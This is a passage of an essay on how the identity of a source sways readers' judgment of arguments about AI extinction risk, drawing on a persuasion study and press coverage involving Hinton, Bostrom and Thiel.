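Famous names matter most when readers have little reason to examine the argument. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981) told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Students who thought it would start in ten years, after they had left, were swayed mainly by whether the proposal came from an education commission or a high school class. Those who might have to take the exam paid more attention to how good the arguments were. Readers who think of extinction as remote may likewise be swayed mainly by who is quoted.

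Reporters can make this worse by treating an endorsement as new evidence. The day after Hubinger gave his unexplained figure, Semafor supported the warning by citing Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who had said that 10 per cent was not unreasonable. His endorsement gave the figure more authority, but readers learned nothing more about where it came from.

Readers can also dismiss a good argument because of who makes it. In January 2023 a critic publicised a racist email that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had sent in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised and called it disgusting, Brownell reports. The email is a good reason to think less of him, but it does not change the strength of his arguments about superintelligence. A story that introduces those arguments through the scandal makes it harder for readers to judge them.

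Sceptics' arguments can also be dismissed because of who makes them. Peter Thiel warned early on that regulating AI too heavily out of fear could do more harm than good. New Humanist observes that this was easy to dismiss because he has invested in AI companies from Palantir to OpenAI, but says the point deserves an answer anyway. Readers would find it easier to consider if it came from an economist with no money in AI.
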